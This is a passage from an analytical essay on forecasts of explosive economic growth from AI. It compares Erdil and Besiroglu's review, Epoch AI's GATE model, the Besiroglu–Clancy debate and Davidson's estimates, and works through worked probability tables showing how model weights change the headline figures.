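| AI is too hard to align with its users' aims | Unlikely | Even partial automation raises output a great deal |
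| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Official estimates have shown little consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | A larger AI workforce could be enough without it |
| People prefer goods and services made by humans | Very unlikely | Too few tasks depend on this preference |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them made labour accumulable |
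| Physical laws limit output | Very unlikely | The economy is nowhere near those limits |

Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to work somewhat like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite Britain, which restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weak evidence about governments that want to limit a technology everywhere, including in their own economies, because Britain wanted the machines in use at home. Erdil and Besiroglu think rules on very large training runs could be enforceable for some time, though cheaper chips and better algorithms would gradually undermine them.

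The rating for fixed inputs began with a less favourable figure. Growth rates have risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, the limit on population growth. A simple rule for estimating probabilities from rare events then gives

1/(1 + 1.5) = 40%

for another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu reduce this because energy use could grow about a thousandfold and the area of built-up land about a hundredfold. Without any gain in efficiency, a hundredfold rise in output at 30% a year would use up the land in under 18 years. That is long enough for explosive growth even on Davidson's stricter definition, which requires more than ten years of it. But the count covers only bottlenecks that someone has thought of, while the 40% was meant to include the others, so a reader might reasonably stay closer to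 40%.

Slow automation is a more serious objection than its rating suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI might need at most ten orders of magnitude more computation to automate everything than to start affecting the economy, and that this increase would take at most 30 to 40 years. They also expect growth to be concentrated near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. In their formula, if ρ is −2 and AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, output grows by 3% in the year when the human share falls from 50% to 49%. Starting from no automation, growth first exceeds 30% in year 95, when the human share falls from 6% to 5%. Even very slow automation would therefore end in explosive growth, but possibly after 2100, and not at all if people kept the last 6% of tasks.

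The alignment objection is that if firms can't trust AI systems to act as intended, people will have to stay in such jobs to supervise the systems and make the important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could block explosive growth if it left 25% of tasks to humans and ρ were −2, as in the eightfold case above. They consider both values pessimistic.

A preference for humans works the same way. People still pay to watch human chess champions, for example, even though computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5% to 10% of tasks might be of this kind. At 10%, output could still rise about 3,000-fold if tasks depend less on one another (ρ = −0.4), compared with only 32-fold at ρ = −2. The result therefore depends as much on ρ as on the share of tasks that stay human, and economists have not directly measured ρ for an economy full of AI workers.

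Epoch AI's review rates the mismeasurement objection on different grounds, because the objection doesn't involve anything holding the economy back. The review cites an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. Being wrong about mismeasurement would also matter little to the review's argument, because an economy that grew explosively without the statistics recording it would still have been transformed.

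### How nine unlikely blockers add up

Even if each objection is unlikely to block explosive growth, together they can make it improbable. If nine independent objections each have a 5% chance of blocking it, the chance that none does is 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 10% each, it is 39%. The table repeats this calculation with Erdil and Besiroglu's ratings, which are "unlikely" for five objections and "very unlikely" for four. The last column assumes complete overlap, meaning that the weaker objections block growth only if the strongest one does.

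| Chance of blocking | None blocks, if independent | None blocks, if they overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Nine objections at 5% | 63% | 95% |
| Nine objections at 10% | 39% | 90% |
| Ratings at the bottom of each band (10% and 1%) | 57% | 90% |
| Ratings at the middle (21.5% and 5.5%) | 24% | 79% |
| Ratings at the top (33% and 10%) | 9% | 67% |

The truth should lie between the columns. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to succeed or fail together, mostly because they depend on how well a large population of AI systems can solve problems. Systems that can work around an energy shortage can probably work around a materials shortage too. Several objections also depend on the same unknown value of ρ.

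Suppose, for example, that AI systems are equally likely to be very good or mediocre at removing obstacles. Each of the nine objections has a 2% chance of blocking explosive growth if the systems are very good and an 18% chance if they are mediocre, so the average is still 10%. The chance that none of them blocks it is 83% in the good case and 17% in the mediocre one, or 50% overall, compared with 39% if the objections were independent.

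Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century, given AI that can do most or all tasks, is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33% to 66%. They call anything below 20% "unreasonably low". Their conclusion depends on the objections being correlated. Treating them as independent, with 25% for each "unlikely" objection and 5% for each "very unlikely" one, both within Erdil and Besiroglu's own bands, gives a 19% chance of explosive growth. The review doesn't measure the correlation, so the conditional estimate depends on a judgement about how much the objections overlap at least as much as on the nine ratings.

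The calculation also assumes that explosive growth follows if nothing on the list blocks it. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that growth models may fail in untested conditions, but they do not quantify that possibility. They also say they looked harder for objections than for supporting arguments, and had become more favourable to explosive growth than economists generally seem to be.

### The odds for this century

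The wording of the overall estimate varies. The abstract calls explosive growth "plausible" with AI that can broadly replace human labour, and high confidence in it "currently unwarranted". The introduction puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at "about even". *Explosive Growth from AI*, the summary on Epoch AI's website, repeats "about even" and later gives "perhaps slightly better than even". Besiroglu, speaking for himself, gave 65% in a debate with the economist Matt Clancy. These are probably all attempts to express the same rough view.

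The conditional and overall estimates are harder to reconcile. If the overall estimate is 50% and the conditional estimate is at most 66%, there must be at least a 76% chance that AI able to do most human work arrives in time, leaving aside explosive growth from other causes. Erdil and Besiroglu don't give a probability for this, but they refer to estimates, including Cotra's, of the resources needed to build such AI.

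For an overall probability of about 50%, the conditional probability has to be 57% with the 88% from Epoch AI's judgement-based combined timeline, or 93% with the 54% from its model-based one. The 57% is well inside the "about as likely as not" band, but 93% would contradict nearly everything in the review about uncertainty. Applying the same band to the 54% gives an overall probability of 18% to 36%, which includes Davidson's 30%.

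Epoch AI's even odds and Davidson's 30% probably differ because they rest on different probabilities of AI arriving, which Davidson put at 45% by 2080. The gap need not reflect any disagreement about growth, since his 60% probability of explosive growth if AI arrives is at least as high as Epoch AI's.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the world economy, turns some of these arguments into growth paths. The user sets the assumptions, and an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Investment in AI increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to do more tasks and allows more digital workers to run on the tasks AI already does. This raises output, which gives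 the planner more to invest.

The share of tasks that AI can do starts to rise at one level of effective compute and reaches 100% at another, and each tenfold increase in between automates the same number of tasks. If the two levels are six orders of magnitude apart, each tenfold increase automates a sixth of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, the transition would take 12 years, or 20 years with a gap of ten orders of magnitude.

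This gap is the main influence on whether automation is abrupt or gradual, while the level needed for full automation affects how soon automation is complete. The parameter ρ again determines how much output rises while people still do some tasks. Users can also change how quickly returns to chip and software research diminish, and how steeply costs rise when the planner tries to expand the chip supply quickly. That last setting can delay growth even when the planner is willing to pay for more chips.

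Of Erdil and Besiroglu's three routes, *GATE* includes the build-up of AI workers and the jump in output from automation, but largely leaves out increasing returns. In the model, AI improves chips and algorithms but not technology in general. Epoch AI chose this partly because many settings would produce hyperbolic growth if research were automated across the economy, and a planner can't sensibly compare plans that all lead to infinite consumption. The omission may make the growth figures too low. In models that rely only on accumulating machines and workers, growth often levels off once automation is complete, and Epoch AI wants to test whether it still does when AI can also speed up general research.

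Other simplifications make the paths too optimistic. AI in the model never runs short of training data, and physical work is harder to automate than office work only to the extent that it needs more compute. The planner also coordinates investment across the whole world, which no government or company can do.

*GATE* gives no overall probability of explosive growth and puts no weight on status-quo growth, since full automation always happens once there is enough effective compute. An optional uncertainty setting lets a user make the planner believe that automation will probably stop at some point, such as half of all tasks. The planner then invests more cautiously, which delays automation, but abandons the belief when tasks beyond that point turn out to be automatable. The weights in this setting apply only to the planner's expectations and don't make a future without full automation any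 more likely.

*GATE* can't properly represent status-quo growth. It includes no productivity growth from sources other than AI, so if automation stalled, growth in income per person would fade instead of continuing at 2%. A forecaster can use the model to study how fast growth might be if AI becomes able to do everything, but needs another source for the probability of that condition and of each set of inputs.

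Epoch AI has since paid more attention to delays that extra computing power can't remove. *GATE* already acknowledged that moving data between chips takes time, which could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. *The future of AI*, a page that collects Epoch AI's forecasting work, includes a July 2026 report on a similar limit in research. It argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, the difficulty of working in parallel could delay a technological singularity. In the research equation, this means a lower λ, the exponent that falls when researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1 and new ideas were no easier to find, growth would take 55 years instead of 27.5 to rise from 10% to 30%. Full automation in 2040 would then bring explosive growth only near the end of the century, unless AI workers had raised growth well above 10% at the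 start.

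## The Besiroglu and Clancy debate: 65% against 10 to 20%

Besiroglu gave his 65% in a written debate with Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation and who put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%. They debated in the spring of 2023, and the magazine Asterisk published the exchange that June as *The Great Inflection?* They knew the same growth models and largely agreed on what those models imply. Their numbers differ mainly because Clancy expects many small obstacles that the models leave out.

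Clancy, the sceptic, was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, the funder that had published Davidson's report. Besiroglu was a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch AI. Both gave their own probabilities, not those of their organisations.

### What the two numbers refer to

Besiroglu set the terms of the debate, which assumes AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do now, such as running companies, designing experiments and directing films. Growth counts as explosive if it is at least ten times the annual rate of the past century and stays there for at least a decade.

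Clancy took this to mean 20% a year, because income per person has grown at about 2%, and Besiroglu also spoke of about 20% growth. This is easier to reach than the usual threshold of 30% growth in GWP. Over ten years, output grows about 6-fold at 20% a year and about 14-fold at 30%. Clancy put most of his probability at the low end of explosive growth, so he would presumably put the probability of 30% growth well below 10% to 20%.

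The two estimates may also assume different things about AI. Besiroglu's 65% assumes that AI automates the vast majority of tasks, which must include a lot of physical work. Clancy's newsletter post announcing the debate, *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, described AI that can do anything *mental* a worker can do, and in the debate he listed a lack of robots among the obstacles to explosive growth. So Clancy may have lowered his estimate because of a doubt about robots that Besiroglu's assumption ruled out. This probably explains only a little of the gap. If Clancy thought robots were 70% likely to follow, and explosive growth was impossible without them, a 15% estimate under his assumption would become about 21% under Besiroglu's.

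### Clancy's assembly line

Besiroglu relied mainly on increasing returns, the feedback loop that AI workers would restart, and Clancy agreed that he had described the models fairly. But Clancy preferred to think about AI using a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which invention consists of a very large number of tasks, all of which must be done. Each task takes 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find, but machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees 1% of the workforce to help with the rest. The two effects cancel, so growth stays at 2% through a century of constant automation, as it did in the United States.

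If machines suddenly took over half the tasks, twice as many people could work on each remaining task, and growth would double to 4%. By the same arithmetic, growth of 20% would require machines to suddenly take over 90% of the tasks. Without further automation, growth would then fall to about 10% in ten years, because ideas would be getting harder to find ten times as fast as before.

Clancy says that full automation would be different. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined robots that design robot factories. Each new design raises the output of robots by 20%, while the next design takes only 10% more effort. If the first design takes a year, the robots will be inventing ten times as fast after about eleven years. This is the same feedback loop that Besiroglu describes. The two men therefore disagree about which model to use only for the period in which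 people still do some of the work. The assembly line describes that period better, since the increasing-returns model includes no human tasks.

### How much the last human tasks matter

Besiroglu replied that Clancy's assembly line model is too rigid, because more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. He thought output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude even if people still did 25% of tasks. The two disagree about the value of ρ in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the share of tasks that people still do. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches Clancy's model.

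| ρ | Rise in output if people keep 25% of tasks | If they keep 10% | Average growth if the rise to 10% takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (assembly line) | 4-fold | 10-fold | 12% |
| −2 | 8-fold | 32-fold | 19% |
| −1 | 16-fold | 100-fold | 26% |
| −0.4 | 128-fold | about 3,200-fold | 50% |

Besiroglu's "one or two orders of magnitude" requires a ρ between about −1.5 and −0.4. But the example he offers as conservative, in which ten times as many digital workers have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, fits a ρ of −2. At that value, adding even more digital workers would have almost no further effect. The rest of the eightfold rise comes from people moving into the jobs that machines can't do.

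Clancy thinks history has already tested ρ. Chips made some kinds of mental work vastly cheaper, and growth did not visibly speed up, so he infers that more machine work is a poor substitute for human work. He adds that the computation used to train AI systems had grown 100-million-fold in a decade, again without moving the growth statistics. (The figure is Besiroglu's, who also says that this computation doubled every six months. That would give only about a millionfold.)

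The test is weaker than it sounds, because it also depends on how many tasks computers took over. If they took over a tenth of all tasks in 50 years, output would have risen by 17% in total with ρ at −2 and by 45% with ρ at −0.4, or roughly 0.3% and 0.7% a year. Economists would struggle to detect either increase in the growth record. Besiroglu makes a similar point in *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview he gave to the podcast Hear This Idea after the debate. He says that most of the computation that matters to the economy still happens in human brains.

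They also disagree about another parameter, the speed of automation. Besiroglu expects the world to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after it has enough for the first 20%. He argues that each older machine automated a small part of production and required costly changes everywhere else, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy points out that growth has not picked up, even though firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive work and now spend far more on research than they did a century ago.

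Besiroglu thinks slow automation would only delay explosive growth, as he and Erdil later argued in their review. Clancy replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that by then people will be rich and may mostly want things that machines can't supply. For example, Taylor Swift's fans can stream her songs at any time, but they still pay a lot to see her live. He could be right about concerts, but his argument holds only if such things make up a large share of all spending.

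### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy's best guess is that AI will take over tasks slowly because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Some experiments can't go faster because crops need time to grow and diseases need time to progress. Many jobs have left no data to learn from, so an AI system might have to learn them at the pace of an apprentice. Planning rules, drug trials and professional licences take time to change. Rival advertisers, political parties and patent lawyers would also use some of the extra intelligence against each other, cancelling out its effect. He doesn't think any one of these obstacles would be enough on its own, but he thinks they add up.

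Besiroglu answers that companies could run experiments side by side. A company could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again a year later. AI systems could also design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. This disagreement is about λ in the research equation. The reply works well for rockets but less well for a drug that takes five years to show its effects, because a hundred simultaneous trials would still take five years.

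On raw materials, Besiroglu asks critics to show that a resource is vital, that nothing can replace it, and that nobody could raise its supply even tenfold. Clancy tentatively suggests rare earth metals but doesn't try to show that they meet these conditions. The dispute is again about a parameter, the amount of output the economy can get from a fixed resource.

Neither man's growth model includes regulation, so here they disagree about how far to trust the models. Besiroglu notes that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government that wanted to stop such runs would need surveillance on an unprecedented scale. But most of Clancy's examples are rules about selling and building things, which cheaper training wouldn't weaken. Besiroglu's better argument is that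 the gains from AI would give people an enormous incentive to change the rules. He accepts that he can't be confident either way.

### Trusting the models at all

Clancy's remaining objection applies to every growth model. Economists make simplifications that do little harm in normal conditions, but the further they extrapolate, the more likely one of those simplifications is to matter. He later gave the example of the growth models of the 1950s, which implied that poor countries would attract investment and catch up quickly, but most didn't. Many countries still use technology about 50 years behind that of the United States, although the designs exist and they could borrow to pay for the equipment. The best performers grew about 10% a year. By his account, the only countries to have grown at 20% are small ones that discovered natural resources.

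This is good evidence that institutions and incentives can make a simple model's predictions wrong. It is weaker evidence about AI, because those countries had to train human workers and could not manufacture them. Besiroglu cites the same East Asian booms in support of his side because they show that an economy can grow at double-digit rates for years.

They also interpret older history differently. Besiroglu thinks the farming and industrial revolutions make large accelerations something of a historical norm. Clancy grants that they happened but notes that nobody attributes them to a sudden influx of intelligence. He has since found another reason for doubt in Angus Maddison's estimates. Between about 1200 and 1600, annual growth exceeded the later industrial average of 1.6% roughly a third of the time, but it never lasted. The industrial revolution made permanent a growth rate that had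 previously occurred only occasionally, whereas growth of 20% a year would be new.

Clancy ends by suggesting that if people can't predict far beyond their experience by pure reasoning, machines that reason may change the world less than people expect. This assumes too quickly that the limits of forecasting also apply to invention.

### Weights that would reproduce the numbers

Neither man published model weights, so the following is a reconstruction. Suppose a forecaster chooses between a model in which AI labour brings increasing returns, with a 90% chance of explosive growth, and an alternative with a 5% chance. A weight of w on the first model gives

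P = 0.90·w + 0.05·(1 − w), so w = (P − 0.05)/0.85.

Besiroglu's 65% then corresponds to a weight of about 71%, and Clancy's 10% to 20% to a weight of about 6% to 18%.

Clancy didn't reject the model, though those weights make it look as if he did. His 10 to 20% also follows if he gives the model Besiroglu's 71% weight but thinks obstacles cut the chance of explosive growth under it from 90% to between 12% and 26%, which is closer to what he argued. Readers can't tell from a single published probability whether the forecaster gave the model a low weight or thought explosive growth was unlikely under it.

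Both figures are also conditional on the AI existing. The table converts them into overall probabilities using the 20% and 80% forecasts for 2100 from Davidson's post for Open Philanthropy. These overall probabilities exclude explosive growth from other causes.

| | Given the AI | Overall, if the AI is 20% likely | Overall, if it is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu | 65% | 13% | 52% |
| Clancy, low | 10% | 2% | 8% |
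| Clancy, high | 20% | 4% | 16% |

Besiroglu gave about an 80% chance of the AI arriving this century, so his overall probability of explosive growth is 52%, which matches the "about even" odds he and Erdil published a few months later. Clancy gave no probability for the AI. If he thought it 80% likely, his overall probability would be 8% to 16%. Someone who shared Besiroglu's view of growth but thought the AI only 20% likely would get 13%, which is within that range.

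### What they have said since

Besiroglu ended the debate by calling anything from 25% to 75% a reasonable balance of the evidence, and he has since moved to the top of that range. In the Hear This Idea interview, he put the probability of explosive growth at about 75% if AI can replace most workers, which corresponds to a weight of 82% in the reconstruction. He then put his overall probability at "close to an 80% chance". The overall probability can be higher only if explosive growth is more likely without such AI than with it, so he probably meant about 75% for both. That would make the arrival of such AI almost certain. His earlier 80% probability of arrival would give an overall probability of 60%, so most of the rise from 52% to about 75% comes from his greater confidence that the AI will arrive, rather than from his view of growth.

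He said in the same interview that he finds the argument from increasing returns the most persuasive. He also conceded that it relies on poor estimates of returns to research, and that US macroeconomic data amount to about three independent data points.

In April 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu again predicted explosive growth once AI can flexibly replace people, but he gave no new probability. He complained that economists cite bottlenecks without saying how much growth they would permit. He estimated that a $30,000 chip performs about as much computation as a human brain. If it ran software as efficient as the brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within a year, so the economy might double in about a year. This calculation does not account for the fall in wages as such chips multiply. Erdil, who was interviewed with him, thought it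 not unreasonable to put the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth at 10% to 20%.

Clancy repeated his 10% to 20% in the 80,000 Hours interview and called it a "weird middle ground" between enthusiasts and sceptics. He expects AI to raise growth, and would find even 5% a year remarkable. Progress in language models had made him somewhat less confident, partly because they seemed likely to automate his old job of writing literature reviews. He would see smaller teams of scientists as one sign that he was wrong, but would give more weight to firms in many industries adopting AI quickly, because his case depends on slow adoption.

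## How far each headline moves when the weights change

Published headline probabilities of explosive growth range from practically zero to well over 90%, partly because forecasters disagree about growth and partly because they answer different questions. The effect of the model weights depends on how the models are combined. If each model's probability is used directly, moving 10 points of weight from status-quo growth to Roodman's model adds 9.5 percentage points to the headline. If growth can explode only after AI replaces human labour, the same shift may add less than 2 points, and the AI forecast matters much more.

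### The published estimates side by side

| Estimate | Event | By | Assumes the AI? | Whose weights | Headline | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model, as rerun by Davidson | First year of 30% growth | 2100 | No | None, a single model | Over 90% | Old data: without those before 1800, the median year moves from 2043 to 2213 |
| Growth multiplier model | First year of 30% growth | 2093 | No | Davidson's discount on old data | 50% | Old data: without those before 1800, the median year moves from 2093 to 2302 |
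| 2018 survey of economists | Average growth to 2100 near 30% | 2100 | No | The experts, unstated | Practically 0 | Shape of the tail: the answers allow up to about 9% |
| Davidson, main text | 30% growth in GWP | 2100 | No | Davidson | Over 10% | AI arrival: 7% if it is 20% likely, 27% if 80% |
| Davidson, appendix | More than ten years of 30% growth in GWP per person | Start before 2100 | No | Davidson | About 30% | AI arrival: 11% if it is 15% likely, 43% if 70% |
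| Epoch AI's combined models | Arrival of transformative AI | 2100 | No | Eight staff members | 54% | Staff weights: 33% to 69%, mostly through Cotra's model |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Widespread automation, then GWP 30% above its earlier peak | 2100 | No | The two authors | About even | How far the objections overlap |
| Besiroglu, in the debate | A decade of roughly 20% growth | After the AI arrives | Yes | Besiroglu, unstated | 65% | How far the last human tasks limit output |
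| Clancy, in the debate | A decade of roughly 20% growth | After the AI arrives | Yes | Clancy, unstated | 10–20% | How far small obstacles add up |

Epoch AI's 54% is only the probability that AI arrives, and Besiroglu's and Clancy's figures are conditional on its arrival, so none of the three is an overall probability of explosive growth.

Davidson's 30% is the easiest to break down because he published every step. He puts the probability that AI arrives at 45%, the probability of explosive growth if it does at 60%, and the probability of explosive growth if it doesn't at 2%, which together give 28%. Adding ten percentage points to the first input would raise the result by 5.8 points, to the second by 4.5, and to the third by 5.5. These effects are similar, so the most uncertain input moves the result most. Davidson's sources for AI arrival have central estimates from 15% to 70%, which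 move the result between 11% and 43%. Taking the probability of explosive growth given AI from his floor of 1/3 to the 75% he would have chosen directly moves the result only between 16% and 35%.

The most thorough published sensitivity analysis is also Davidson's, but it tests the growth multiplier model, which isn't part of the calculation behind his headline 30%. A reader could reject that model completely without changing the 30%.

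### One mixture for all the models

Combining the models in one mixture shows how each weight affects the combined probability. The weights here are illustrative, and no forecaster has published them. Roodman might not think the exercise necessary, because he argues that a forecaster need not formally blend historical base rates with knowledge of present circumstances, and that the "informal friction" between perspectives is often more useful.

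The probabilities of explosive growth by 2100 are about 95% for Roodman's model, 50% for the growth multiplier model and 0% for status-quo growth. The 95% is a rounded guess based on Davidson's rerun of Roodman's model, which reaches 90% in 2065, because he gives no figure for 2100. If the model has a weight of 10%, using 90% or 99% instead would change the headline probability by at most half a percentage point.

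The other component is semi-endogenous growth, where an explosion requires AI. Its probability p is the AI-arrival probability times the conditional explosion probability. Davidson's floors of 30% and 1/3 make p 10%, and his central estimates of 45% and 60% make it 27%. An 80% chance of the AI and an even chance of an explosion would make it 40%. The headline is then

P = 0.95·w_R + 0.50·w_M + 0·w_S + p·w_A,

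where the weights are for Roodman's model, the multiplier model, status-quo growth and the AI branch, in that order. With weights of 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%,

P = 9.5% + 10% + 0% + 0.5·p.

That gives 24.5% if p is 10% and 39.5% if p is 40%. The grid repeats the calculation for other weightings.

| Weighting | Roodman | Multiplier | Status quo | AI branch | P if p = 10% | P if p = 27% | P if p = 40% |
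|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 39.5% |
| Trust in long-run history | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 46.5% | 51.6% | 55.5% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 46.3% |
| Trust in growth theory | 5% | 10% | 20% | 65% | 16.3% | 27.3% | 35.8% |
| Mostly status quo | 5% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 12.3% | 16.5% | 19.8% |
| No hyperbolic models | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 30.0% |
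| Nearly all status quo | 0% | 5% | 80% | 15% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 8.5% |

Moving 10 points of weight from status-quo growth to Roodman's model adds 9.5 points to the headline. Moving them to the multiplier model adds 5 points, and moving them to the AI branch adds 1 point if p is 10% or 4 points if p is 40%. Whether recent growth is semi-endogenous or just steady therefore makes little difference to this headline, unless one expects the AI.

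With the starting weights and p at 10%, the two hyperbolic models have 30% of the weight but supply 19.5 of the 24.5 points. Their probabilities deserve at least as much scrutiny as their weights. Davidson tried fitting both models separately to data from before 1600 and from after 1800:

| Data | Roodman's model: median year of 30% growth | Roodman's model: scale effect B | Growth multiplier: median year |
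|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2020 | 2043 | 0.55 | 2093 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1600 | 2951 | 0.18 | 2166 |
| 1800 to 2020 | 2213 | 0.03 | 2302 |

Growth accelerates in both halves, but neither half gives a median before 2100. Earlier medians come from joining the two halves, with the industrial revolution in between. B for the early half also depends heavily on the start date, rising from 0.18 to 0.50 when Davidson started in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE to leave out any effect of the first farming.

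Someone who regards the industrial revolution as a one-off could reasonably use the pre-1600 fits. The multiplier model then gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2054 and 50% by 2166, so very roughly 26% by 2100. If we assume Roodman's model gives nearly zero by then, the headline falls from 24.5% to about 10% with the starting weights unchanged.

The right weights also depend on the forecast date. Based on the raw data alone, Davidson would give more weight to recent steady growth when forecasting the near future, because those figures are newer and better. Over longer periods, he would give more weight to the long-run acceleration. Weights chosen for 2100 are therefore probably too favourable to explosive growth for a 2040 forecast.

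### The weight each model needs for a 10% headline

A single model justifies Davidson's "more than 10%" if the weight on it exceeds 10% divided by the model's own probability of explosive growth. This assumes that all the remaining weight goes to status-quo growth, with a 0% chance of an explosion. In the last column, that chance is 5%. Davidson quoted the AI forecasts of 80% and 20% by 2100 from Cotra's report and his own historical analogies.

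| Model | Its probability by 2100 | Weight needed | Weight needed with a 5% tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 95% | 11% | 6% |
| Growth multiplier model | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| AI branch, 80% × 1/2 | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| AI branch, 80% × 1/3 | 27% | 38% | 23% |
| AI branch, 20% × 1/3 | 7% | Unreachable | Unreachable |

A small weight on Roodman's model is enough to put the headline above 10%. That helps explain why the long-run data matter so much to people who defend such a headline, and why their critics concentrate on the ancient figures. A forecaster who gives hyperbolic curves no weight has to rely on AI to reach 10%. If the AI is only 20% likely, then even with full weight on the AI model, the probability of explosive growth given that AI must be at least 50%.

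Benjamin Jones's sceptical forecast of "very unlikely" is compatible with a good deal of confidence in semi-endogenous theory or with very little. If it means about 5%, it could come from a 75% weight on the AI branch, a 20% chance that AI arrives and a 1/3 chance of an explosion if it does. It could also come from a weight of about 19% and an 80% chance of arrival, with the same chance of an explosion given AI.

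A tail of 5% nearly halves the weight needed on Roodman's model. Status-quo models usually have no such tail, but Davidson suggests that economists could estimate one by adding a parameter to the low-frequency models that lets long-run growth accelerate or slow down. He didn't build such a model, but he suspects that one fitted to data since 1900 would probably show growth slowing, with a small probability of slight acceleration. The chance of an explosion would be small, but larger than in the models he reviewed.

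### When the AI forecast runs through every model

The mixture includes AI in only one of its four models, which is convenient but doesn't match what the forecasters argue.

Davidson thinks the hyperbolic models are trustworthy only if AI can replace human workers, because extra output no longer produces extra people. If he is right, the 95% and the 50% are conditional on such AI arriving, and a forecaster should multiply both by the probability that it arrives.

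Erdil and Besiroglu found that the standard models behind status-quo growth also predict explosive growth once AI can substitute for labour. In an early model from a 2001 paper by Hanson, replacing all workers with computers raised growth from 4.3% a year to about 45%. Anyone who trusts such a model should expect explosive growth if that kind of AI is developed, unless bottlenecks prevent it.

The next table applies these two corrections to the starting weights, with Davidson's 45% for AI arrival and 60% for an explosion given AI.

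| Assumption | Headline | Effect of moving 10 points of weight from status quo to Roodman | Effect of 10 more points on AI arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI branch depends on AI | 33.0% | +9.5 | +3.0 |
| The hyperbolic models also need AI, and status-quo growth continues regardless | 22.3% | +4.3 | +5.0 |
| Every model needs AI, and status-quo growth also ends if it arrives | 27.7% | +1.6 | +6.2 |

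When every model needs AI, the weights affect only the conditional explosion probability. The calculation is

P = 0.45 × (0.1 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.7 × 60%) = 27.7%.

This almost exactly matches Davidson's result, partly by luck. The two hyperbolic models average 65% at these weights, close to his 60%, so how the weight is divided makes little difference. The division would matter more if the other models had a lower conditional probability.

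Forecasters still disagree about what a weight on status-quo growth means. It could mean that the past century's growth was steady for reasons that would disappear if machines replaced workers, or that growth would stay near 2% even then. Davidson's 75% for semi-endogenous models concerns the explanation of past growth. Clancy's doubts are about future growth, since he assumes the AI arrives and still expects obstacles. Two forecasters could both put 20% on "status quo" but mean different things by it, and at the starting weights their headline probabilities would differ by more than 5 percentage points.

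### When several inputs move together

A sensitivity test usually changes one input and holds the others fixed. For a product of uncertain inputs, this understates the range. Take the AI branch alone, and suppose a forecaster is unsure of three inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI branch | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| AI arrival in time | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Explosion given AI | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

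With all three inputs at their middle values, the branch adds 11% to the headline probability. Varying only AI arrival changes this figure to between 4.5% and 18%, and varying either of the other inputs alone changes it less. The branch adds 2% when all three inputs are low and 32% when all three are high.

All three inputs could easily move in the same direction, even though they appear as separate terms in a formula, because people often choose them in the same mood and from the same evidence. Someone who sees AI systems take over more and more research work may conclude that labour-replacing AI is closer, that it will meet fewer bottlenecks, and that models with accumulable labour are the right ones to use. Someone who sees firms struggle to get any benefit from the same systems may revise all three downwards.

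Davidson might say 15% or 60% on another day, and changes in two inputs would explain that range without either taking an extreme value. A 70% chance that the AI is developed and an 85% chance that it then causes explosive growth give about 60%, while chances of 30% and 45% give roughly 15%.

Which conclusions survive depends on how much disagreement counts as reasonable. Suppose each of the four models must get a weight of at least 5%, the probability that AI arrives is between 20% and 80%, and the probability of an explosion given AI is between 1/3 and 2/3. If only the AI branch depends on AI, the headline probability can be anywhere from 8% to 86%. The upper figure requires a weight of 85% on Roodman's model, a weight Roodman himself would not defend. Capping it at 30% lowers the maximum to 63%. If the hyperbolic models also depend on AI, the minimum falls from 8% to about 2%.

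Within those limits, nobody can justify near-certainty of explosive growth, or a probability of one in a thousand. To get that low, a forecaster has to give at least one of these models practically no weight. Davidson made this point when he argued that ruling out explosive growth means positively rejecting every theory that makes it plausible. Claims between these extremes depend more on the weights. His claim that the probability exceeds 10% holds for most of the weightings in the grid, but fails for someone who puts 80% on status-quo growth, or who drops the hyperbolic models and expects little from AI. The claim that explosive growth is more likely than not holds only with a lot of trust in long-run history or with a confident AI forecast.

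### Can evidence settle the weights?

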